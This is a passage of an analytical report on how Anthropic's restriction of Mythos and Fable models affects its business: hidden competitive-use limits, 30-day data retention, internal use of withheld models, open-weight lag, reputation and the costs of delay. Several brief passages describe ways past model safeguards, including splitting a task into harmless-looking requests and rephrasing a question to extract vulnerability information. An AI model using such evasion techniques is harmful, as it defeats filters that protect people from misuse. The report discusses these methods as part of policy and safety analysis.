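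Much of the anger was about the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its hacking and biology filters, which notify users when triggered. A hidden limit also affects people who aren't building a rival model. An academic testing Fable on AI research, for example, might unknowingly measure the weakened version and publish the wrong result. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes critics' fears that the restrictions would obstruct academic tests and public-interest research.

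Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic gave in and said it would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and let users see when this happened. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and explained its original reasoning. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch sooner, with few false alarms.

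That is a believable engineering reason for the secrecy, but it doesn't explain why the limit existed. The change ended the secrecy but kept the limit, so rivals still can't get Fable's best help with building a frontier model. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Thompson didn't mind that Anthropic doesn't want to help competitors, but he took the original policy as a sign that the company thinks nobody else should be building frontier models.

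Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI down, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. By definition, he said, the frontier wouldn't advance. This isn't quite right, because a lab in second place could use the model to overtake the leader and advance the frontier. But Howard had noticed that Anthropic, citing its worry about the pace of AI, limited its rivals' use of Fable for frontier research while its own researchers carried on using the model.

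The limit treated careful rivals the same as careless ones. One would expect a distinction if, as Anthropic could argue, the reason for the limit was that its own safeguards make its progress less dangerous than other companies'. When it launched Fable, Anthropic announced plans to give vetted security and biology researchers access without the relevant filters, but it offered nothing similar to AI developers with good safeguards. Its system card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". The safety reason may well be sincere, but the limit's design fits the commercial reason better.

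### Keeping customers' data for 30 days

Anthropic also now keeps all customer traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Some business customers had previously been promised that Anthropic would keep nothing.

The safety case for keeping a month of records is good. An attacker can divide a job into many requests that each look harmless, and a filter that checks them one at a time may pass them all. With the records, Anthropic can connect the requests and work out how someone got past the filters. It can also find harmless requests that the filters block by mistake. The company promised not to train new Claude models on this data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. It also promised to log every time a person looks at the data, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

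Thompson makes the commercial case in Stratechery. Labs increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning, and records of real work are some of the best material for it. He cites an estimate that a $200 subscription buys $8,000 worth of Claude tokens, and thinks labs offer such generous plans partly to get usage data. He also points out that Anthropic could have made its promise not to train on the records harder to break by storing them with a third party, but didn't. He predicts that the company will eventually train on them if customers tolerate the new policy, which would contradict its written promise.

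The records can help Anthropic against competitors even if it keeps the promise. Distillation appears as a pattern across thousands of requests, which is much easier to find in a month of traffic than in one message. Anthropic describes distillation as a safety problem because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, so searching the records for rivals would presumably be a permitted use.

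### Using a withheld model in-house

A lab can put a model to work on its own research before it sells the model to anyone, and can go on doing so if it never sells it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public could buy a model of that class, and for those weeks almost none of the company's competitors could use one. (Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, had it through Glasswing, but only for security work.)

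The value of those weeks depends on how much the model speeds up research. Suppose a lab keeps a model to itself for 15 weeks and works twice as fast because of it. The lab does 30 weeks' worth of research in that time and gains 15 weeks on a rival without such help. If it works only 1.4 times as fast, it does 21 weeks' worth and gains six.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has made the most thorough outside attempt to measure the speed-up at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear goals, so it is easy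 to tell whether the model has succeeded.

The estimate is rough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate comes largely from an index that combines many tests into one score. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that many of the tests have clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

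METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The models may misjudge their own contribution, but error is unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

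Anthropic's own assessments also reflect the change since the spring. In June the company reported that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, even though its staff used Mythos 5 heavily. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR later judged it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", defined as an observed or expected doubling of pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argued that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

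Not all of this comes from holding models back. Anthropic's researchers can use a model just as well while the company sells it, and Fable 5 was on general sale for much of the period METR studied. Withholding a model denies rivals the same help. That matters less to OpenAI, which has strong models of its own, than to a smaller lab that would otherwise have paid to use Anthropic's.

Anthropic also withholds information about how it got faster. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company had given nearly the same reason for weakening Fable. The redactions protect trade secrets and may also keep a dangerous race from speeding up.

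### How long does the lead last?

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted at most about five months, from the Mythos announcement to the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Open-weight models are further behind, but they matter more for distillation and prices, because any cloud company can host them and undercut the labs.

Researchers measure the gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and finding when a closed model (one that only its developer can distribute) first did as well. Their estimates vary considerably. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind overall in December. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests.

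| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

Epoch's October figure and Raschka's can both be right because they measure different things. Epoch looked only at cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Raschka compared overall scores seven weeks later and found that the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model can be three months behind at most tasks and six months behind at hacking. The gap also depends on the country of origin. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count,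 nearly twice as far behind as Kimi.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones also depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so its score may overstate its ability. A customer who switched to an open model because of its public scores might find it less capable than expected.

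If Epoch's October estimate applies to Mythos Preview, the public would be able to download a model of similar hacking ability between early October and early November 2026. This is only a rule of thumb, since Mythos was an unusually large step forward in hacking. But open-weight models can already do some of the work that made Mythos worrying. In late October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. That is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look.

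Tom Uren concluded in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), that the debate over restricting Mythos no longer mattered. Epoch estimated that a downloadable model would match Mythos six to seven months after April, so by that estimate he was several months early. The gap gave Anthropic time to sell Mythos Preview at $25 and $125, replace it with a cheaper model and launch Fable.

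Open-weight models were already slow to catch up at hacking when every leading model was on sale, so their longer lag in cybersecurity doesn't prove that restriction works. Restriction could explain such a lag, since labs guard hacking ability most closely and developers who depend on distillation should fall furthest behind where they can't use the model they want to copy. But AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, before anyone had restricted Mythos, and found that it had since narrowed.

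## What does a lab gain from a reputation for caution?

A lab that calls its model too dangerous to release is claiming that the model is powerful and that the lab is careful. Both claims can bring in money. A bank that believes them may buy the lab's other products, and an engineer who believes them may apply for a job there.

A lab's claim that its model is powerful helps it sell even to people who doubt that the lab is cautious. A bank may suspect that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for show and still be impressed that the model found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. In April the bank couldn't buy Mythos, but it could buy Opus from the same company. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that a technology able to end civilisation can surely deal with your work emails. A claim to caution, however, depends on the model seeming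 powerful, because nobody gets credit for withholding a harmless one.

Most people can't test a frontier model themselves. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk*, written for public-relations staff, argues that the public instead judges a model by signs such as who has access and who seems worried. Restricting a model leaves even fewer people able to test it, so these signs matter more.

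### GPT-2 and the press

Caution can bring a lab publicity, because a machine too dangerous to publish makes a better news story than a modest advance in predicting text. The clearest example is OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019. The Guardian ran a headline telling readers to brace for "the robot apocalypse". Within days, most other news sites had some version of the story, according to an essay by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, carried by Zeus News. Lipton thought many outlets had paraphrased the first few articles. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) said the lab had "catapulted itself into the public eye".

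Many researchers were annoyed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it except to generate hype. Anima Anandkumar, a prominent AI researcher, accused the lab of using the danger as clickbait. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, and others called the decision an irresponsible publicity stunt. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out the theory that OpenAI knew reporters would give more space to dangerous AI, so it withheld the model to get coverage that would make its safety work look more valuable.

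OpenAI let journalists try GPT-2 before most researchers could, so it was clearly seeking coverage. That doesn't settle its motive, because a lab would also want coverage if it hoped to start a debate about what researchers should publish, as OpenAI said it did. Lipton, one of the critics, allowed that OpenAI's staff might have been genuinely worried.

His stronger objection was that GPT-2 was an ordinary step that any of dozens of labs might have taken within a month or two, which would make withholding it pointless. He probably underrated the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* cites the LAMBADA test, in which a model predicts a word that depends on a long passage. The test is scored by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the right word a higher probability. By OpenAI's account, the previous best score was 99. GPT-2 scored 8.6, and people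 score between 1 and 2.

Most people who worked on AI policy approved of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, even those who didn't think the model was especially risky. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* explains that they liked seeing a lab try to set norms for publishing research that others could misuse. So OpenAI gained a reputation for caution among policy specialists but lost goodwill among researchers, who valued openness and wanted to check its results.

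When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it also published its own account of the nine-month delay. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse. The researchers had monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, where some people discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI believed press attention had prompted it. OpenAI's warning about misuse had therefore attracted some potential misusers, though apparently not capable ones.

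This falls short of proving a false alarm, because the public had only the smaller models for most of the period, and OpenAI admitted that it couldn't easily see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. It is equally hard to show that the delay prevented harm. Two students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that withholding GPT-2 would not stop a motivated group from reproducing it.

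Other labs copied parts of the method. The makers of Grover, a model that could write fake news, released it in steps, and Hugging Face decided not to release some of its internal models. Several people took the experience with them from OpenAI to Anthropic, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, an Anthropic founder who had defended the GPT-2 decision in public.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos avoided the main weakness of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, which had predicted harm that nobody could yet observe. Anthropic described particular flaws in particular programs, which the programs' maintainers could check. OpenAI gave GPT-2 to four university research groups under a non-commercial agreement, while many of Anthropic's partners in Glasswing were large companies that could become paying customers.

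### Business customers

Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and what companies want to buy, because businesses value trust and reliability. This is plausible. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful. But a lab can get that benefit from safety research without withholding any models.

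Glasswing gave Anthropic regular contact with the people in charge of security at large companies. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, called the programme a responsible initiative and "pretty great brand-building" (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). Security specialists rely on sharing information about threats, so he expected them to think well of a company that works with them. They also often have a say in whether their employer may use a new AI product.

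That is an informed guess about buyers' feelings. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* lists reliability, security and business value as challenges for AI adoption. A reputation for caution might reassure a company about reliability and security, but it wouldn't make an expensive or mediocre model worth buying. We can still only guess how many orders it wins.

Anthropic's lead with businesses also predates the Mythos announcement. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes its position largely to an early focus on business customers. One of its precautions, keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, seems to have put some business customers off, and Mowshowitz lists it among the likely reasons for a weak third quarter.

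### Staff and recruits

AI researchers can choose their employer, and many of them worry about what they are building. Delaney and colleagues wrote that companies with better reputations for safety would "probably" find it easier to attract the best people. They assumed this in their analysis of incentives and didn't test it.

A reputation for caution helps a lab recruit, but the people it attracts will notice when the lab falls short, and some of them will say so publicly. The State of AI describes the best-known individual case. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic early in 2026 because of its safety reputation and resigned in September, warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. He said that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors pressed on.

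Holding models back may not reassure employees either. *模型太强而不敢发布* ("Models too powerful to dare release"), a Chinese news article by Liu (2026), relays a report based on accounts from more than 20 people inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees were no longer sure that the companies' unreleased models could be safely released to the public, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that the company had recently postponed the first stage of training for one model to strengthen security. That postponement is more relevant to an employee with these worries than the list of customers allowed to use Mythos.

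None of this measures how much restraint helps a lab hire. It would help to compare the share of job offers that candidates accept and the share of staff who leave in the months before and after April 2026. A researcher would still have to adjust these figures for pay, because employees of a company about to sell shares have a strong financial reason to stay.

### Investors

Anthropic was worth about $380 billion when it announced Mythos, and was reportedly preparing to go public. Serazio argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that talk of extinction supports the impression that they are, whether or not anyone intends it to.

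In June, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analysis for investors, rated Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 using five weighted measures, which give a sense of what they look at.

| What PitchBook scored | Weight |
|---|---|
| Quality of revenue | 25% |
| Capital efficiency (growth for the money spent) | 20% |
| Freedom to change how the company is governed | 20% |
| How long its advantages over competitors will last | 20% |
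| Independence from suppliers of computing power | 15% |

Caution isn't on the list, though it could affect some of the scores. Anthropic did best on revenue quality, partly because PitchBook estimated that existing customers would spend $1.40 for every dollar they had spent a year earlier. If a reputation for caution helps keep those customers, investors are already paying for it as part of revenue quality.

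Anthropic had its best opportunity to use AI's dangers as a selling point with investors in October, when it published its S-1, the document that American companies must file before first selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noted that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages covered risks to the business. Mowshowitz, however, thought Anthropic had mentioned extinction only briefly, played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and tried to sound like a normal company.

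Both accounts can be accurate, because lawyers write the risk section of an S-1 to protect the company if something goes wrong and investors sue. The tone of the rest of the filing is a better guide to what Anthropic thought investors wanted to hear. Mowshowitz's reading doesn't fit the idea that fear sells shares, though it is one person's reading of a very long document.

### Governments

Officials took Mythos seriously almost at once. *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* (Urwin, 2026) describes an open letter from the British government to business leaders. The government wrote that its tests had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any other it had tried, and urged companies to improve their defences. In the United States, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup reportedly got access to Mythos after government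 officials pressed for it. The National Security Agency used the model even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow some military uses.

Officials urged the country's largest banks to try Mythos, an endorsement few companies can hope for. But they seem to have been responding to the model's power more than to Anthropic's good character. The agency's decision is the strongest evidence of this, since it adopted the model while another part of the government was punishing the company for a different kind of caution.

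A reputation for caution could also give a lab some influence over the rules governments write for the industry, but the lab can't choose how officials react to its warnings. PRmoment mentions reported talks between the European Union and Anthropic over what Mythos could mean for banks and critical infrastructure, and concludes that a company that calls its product a serious risk may speed up regulation of it.

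A lab that presents itself as cautious also has to live up to that claim. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Urwin summarises, a group of unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on launch day, partly by using one member's credentials as an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the group had gone beyond an outside supplier's system. This would be a minor embarrassment for most software companies, but it was more damaging for Anthropic because the company had just said publicly that it was controlling who could use the model.

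### The public

Most people will never buy access to Anthropic's restricted models. Their opinion matters because they vote, and because many of them use AI at work or pay for a subscription. Delaney and colleagues cite surveys from 2023 in which majorities worried about AI's risks and supported safety efforts. In 2026 Serazio called AI deeply unpopular and linked to a Pew Research Center poll. These surveys are about AI as a whole, so to learn whether restraint improves a lab's standing, a pollster would have to ask about labs by name before and after one withholds a model.

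Amodei doesn't seem to think Anthropic has won the public's trust. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of looking for new ways to cheat them, and that a cheerful advertising campaign wouldn't change their minds. He thought curing cancer would, and he accepted the criticism that AI companies hadn't yet delivered on such promises.

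Television commercials for AI don't appear to use fear at all. Serazio studied more than seventy of them and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter. If danger does help sell AI, it probably appeals to businesses and investors.

### Marketing by fear

In the most quoted accusation, Sam Altman called Anthropic's handling of Mythos "fear-based marketing" on a podcast in April 2026. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. He also said that some people in the industry use safety as an excuse to keep AI in few hands.

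The joke gets the payment backwards, since the $100 million was the value of the usage that Anthropic was giving away. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls that Altman himself wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. OpenAI was also limiting GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to a few organisations that spring. Altman is a poor witness because he has done the same thing, but he could still be right about why it works.

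Critics with no product to sell have made broader versions of the charge. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who predict extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. He adds that the predictions distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the word "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a product. He blames journalists for repeating executives' estimates of doom without asking for evidence, and writes that companies would pay dearly for a tenth of the coverage.

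*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the fullest reply. Alexander begins with experts who have no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. He then shows that executives held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, and later argued inside OpenAI that its work was too dangerous to release. Finally, Alexander thinks these supposed plots would be incredibly stupid business plans.

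His evidence is strong against the idea that AI companies invented the danger. It is weaker against Serazio, who accepts that the fear may be real and says that it helps sell products anyway. A researcher's fear of extinction also doesn't show whether Anthropic needed to keep Mythos from a mid-sized bank in April 2026, because a person can sincerely believe in a large danger and still exaggerate a particular product's part in it, perhaps without noticing.

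Alexander's point about bad business plans depends on the audience. Warning voters that your product might kill them invites restrictions on it. Anthropic told prospective investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases. Warning companies about software flaws they can fix carries much less of that risk. If Anthropic had wanted to profit from fear, Glasswing would have been a much more sensible way to do it than talking about extinction.

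Repeated warnings can also make people stop listening. Jones complains that the industry has spent years announcing unimaginable risks that never arrive, and that citizens no longer know what to believe. Some of his own claims look weaker now. In October he wrote that there was no evidence of AI improving itself, but a month later METR estimated that AI accounted for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Still, if readers share his exasperation, the damage he describes is real, because they will ignore accurate warnings along with exaggerated ones.

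Warnings that others can check should suffer less from this. If a lab reports a way to crash a server, the server's maintainers can quickly try it. Sceptics can't test predictions of a flood of fake news or the end of humanity in the same way. Experts have disputed how far Mythos surpassed other models at hacking, but they had results to argue about, which few people had for GPT-2 in February 2019.

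### Did the publicity sell anything?

Anthropic's sales grew enormously in 2026, but the dates give little support for crediting the Mythos story. The Information put annualised revenue at $19 billion after the first two months of the year and attributed the growth to Anthropic's coding tools. The existence of Mythos only became public in March, through a leak.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Growth since the row above |
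|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | |
| End of February 2026 | $19 billion | 111% in two months |
| 6 April | over $30 billion | 58% in about five weeks |
| May | over $47 billion | 57% in about four to eight weeks |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the day after the date of the third figure in the table. To keep growing at the same percentage rate, it would have had to reach $47 billion by about 12 May. If it got there later in the month, its growth rate fell after the announcement. The gain in dollars was still the largest in the table, so measuring growth in dollars rather than percentages could suggest that the announcement helped.

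A slowdown wouldn't prove that the publicity failed, because Anthropic was short of chips that spring and might not have been able to serve all the customers it attracted. Some of the effect might have appeared months later, or as longer waits instead of higher revenue.

By the third quarter, Anthropic had more computing power and the public could buy Fable. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue reached about $17 billion but growth had slowed. Revenue was still 45 percent higher than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on disappointment with several versions of Opus, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and the data rule. Anthropic's reputation for caution hadn't obviously changed, but it didn't stop customers from noticing a better model elsewhere.

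To isolate the effect, Anthropic could compare customers who had different reasons to care about the news. Suppose, using invented figures, that banks and clothing retailers had both been increasing their spending on Claude by 30 percent a month, and that after the announcement banks increase theirs by 35 percent a month and retailers by 25. The retailers' growth has fallen by 5 points, presumably for reasons that affected everybody, such as the shortage of chips. The banks' growth would probably have fallen by 5 points too, but it rose by 5, so the best estimate of the effect on banks is 10 points. That estimate would be too high if something else had drawn banks to Claude in the same weeks, such as a new product for finance, and too low if the news had also impressed retailers.

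This comparison would still mix the two messages, since a bank might have bought more because it thought Anthropic was careful or because it thought Anthropic was the best. To separate them, researchers could show one randomly chosen group of buyers an account of what Mythos can do, show another group the same account plus the decision to restrict the model, and ask both which supplier they would choose. If the groups answered alike, the restriction would have added nothing. Anthropic's sales staff could get a rougher answer by asking new customers why they came.

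## What does holding a model back cost a lab?

A six-week delay can cost a lab from almost nothing to nearly a third of the extra money a new model would have earned, depending mostly on whether rivals wait too.

### Late sales and lost sales

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would earn its lab $100 million a week more than the old one until a rival releases something equally good, 20 weeks after the planned launch. If the lab launches on time, it makes an extra $2 billion. If it launches six weeks late and the rival's release date stays the same, it gets only 14 weeks of that extra revenue and permanently loses $600 million.

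If every lab waits six weeks, the first lab still gets its 20 weeks, only later. At 10 percent interest a year, receiving $2 billion six weeks late costs about $23 million. In this example, delaying alone costs 26 times as much as delaying together, so a lab leader who wants to slow down has a strong reason to ask the other labs to slow down too. Dario Amodei did so in an essay on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both supported him, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

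Long delays were easier when labs had fewer close competitors. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic's lead with Mythos lasted about five months at most, which is shorter than that delay.

A lab that delays also waits longer to recover what it spent on training, but the added cost is small relative to that spending. If a model cost $1 billion to train, six weeks' interest at the same rate comes to about $12 million.

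Contracts for computing power are a bigger worry. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. Some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was so short of chips that it could use any it saved by restricting Mythos to serve other paying customers. If it ends up with more chips than its customers need, holding back a model will cost it much more than it did in April, because it will still have to pay for the chips that model would have used.

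### Customers who move to a rival

Business customers adopt a good new model quickly. The Reuters story in The Straits Times reported that within 16 days of its launch, GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13 percent of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, a company-expenses platform, compared with about 8 percent for Claude Fable. It also reported that users of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, had just spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

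Anyone could buy Fable at the time, so Anthropic wasn't losing this business by holding the model back. Still, a lab that kept its best model from the public would have been even more exposed to a rival like Astra.

Some investors told Reuters that they weren't worried, because large companies take a long time to replace a supplier. Anthropic also had a big lead, with annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, while OpenAI's had passed $40 billion that month. A lab with many established customers can therefore hold a model back for a while before losing much business, which a newcomer trying to win its first customers can't do.

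A week after Amodei's essay, three people told Reuters that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum before selling shares to the public. One of them said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Amodei had asked for an industry-wide slowdown, so considering a new model didn't necessarily contradict his position. If Anthropic had slowed down alone, it would have borne the higher cost in the example.

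### Lost feedback

When a lab releases a model to the public, outsiders find problems that its own testers missed. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, cites media reports that within three days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon's researchers got it to reveal information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question. Glasswing's members had permission to do security work with Mythos, so they had little reason to look for ways around filters meant for the public.

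Customers also find uses for a model that its developers wouldn't think of. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a researcher at a frontier lab makes this point, saying that labs have far less expertise in every field other than AI. For instance, a lab's engineers may not know which parts of a chemist's work the model does badly, or what a chemist would pay to have that work done well.

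A restricted release keeps some of this feedback. Anthropic could learn a lot about hacking from 50 organisations using Mythos Preview for security, but very little about chemistry.

### What AI researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, partly to find out whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research or keep them for their own use. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

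Of the twenty interviewees who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave more mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. The researchers then counted how many interview transcripts contained each argument.

| Argument | What it favours | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Internal use | 12 |
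| Limited compute | Internal use | 10 |
| Security, and stopping abilities from spreading | Internal use | 6 |
| Financial pressure | Release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Release | 7 |
| Business model and company culture | Release | 6 |
| Value of customers' specialised uses | Release | 4 |
| Secrets would get out anyway | Release | 3 |

The financial argument is that labs depend on investors, who want to see growing revenue. A startup founder said "holding a model back is expensive" and that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year. Some participants also thought that no developer could afford to withhold a model while competitors were selling theirs.

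But if a model is good enough at AI research, keeping it internal could be more profitable than selling access to it. A former frontier-lab researcher argued that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a lab that sold that compute to customers for $300,000 would be $700,000 worse off than if it had used the model itself.

The counts show how often people raised an argument, which is a poor measure of its strength. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to be meaningful in a group this size. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Field and colleagues found some of them through papers on self-improving AI and others through recommendations, so the group had probably thought about the subject more than most AI researchers. One author decided which arguments each transcript contained.

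Events in 2026 fit the mixed answers best. One PhD student predicted that labs would keep their strongest model and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Anthropic did something similar in June when it sold Fable to everyone but limited the model's help with AI development. Participants who mentioned government intervention generally expected officials to stop labs from keeping their strongest models to themselves, but that month American officials ordered a lab to cut off some of its users.

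### What Anthropic told investors

The founder's argument about fundraising applies less well to Anthropic a year later. Mowshowitz calculates from the company's S-1 that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A company with that much money can survive a delayed model, though its managers may still fear that slower growth would lower the share price.

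Anthropic warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. It disclosed, for example, that it had delayed the first stage of a new model's training by more than a month to better protect the weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

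Anthropic also gave investors the opposite warning. It said that its success depends heavily on having the best frontier models and, in a line Mills quotes, that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Shareholders could therefore lose money if Anthropic is too careful or not careful enough, so its lawyers had good reason to mention both risks.

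Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty makes it easier for the directors to defend withholding a profitable model. It doesn't force them to withhold one, because they could conclude that releasing it would benefit humanity.

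Outside shareholders would struggle to overrule them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can generally choose a majority of the board. The seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders.

In June Axios suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because of its public-benefit status. There was little sign of this on 19 November, when the shares, which Anthropic had priced at $83, opened 34 percent higher, EconoTimes reported. Nobody can know what investors would have paid for shares in an ordinary company with the same models, but those who had read about the delays were evidently still keen to buy.

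### Political backlash

Anthropic also told investors that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could cost them money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes its warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Officials might investigate the company, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and visa decisions for its staff. President Trump had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". Anthropic said it still expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

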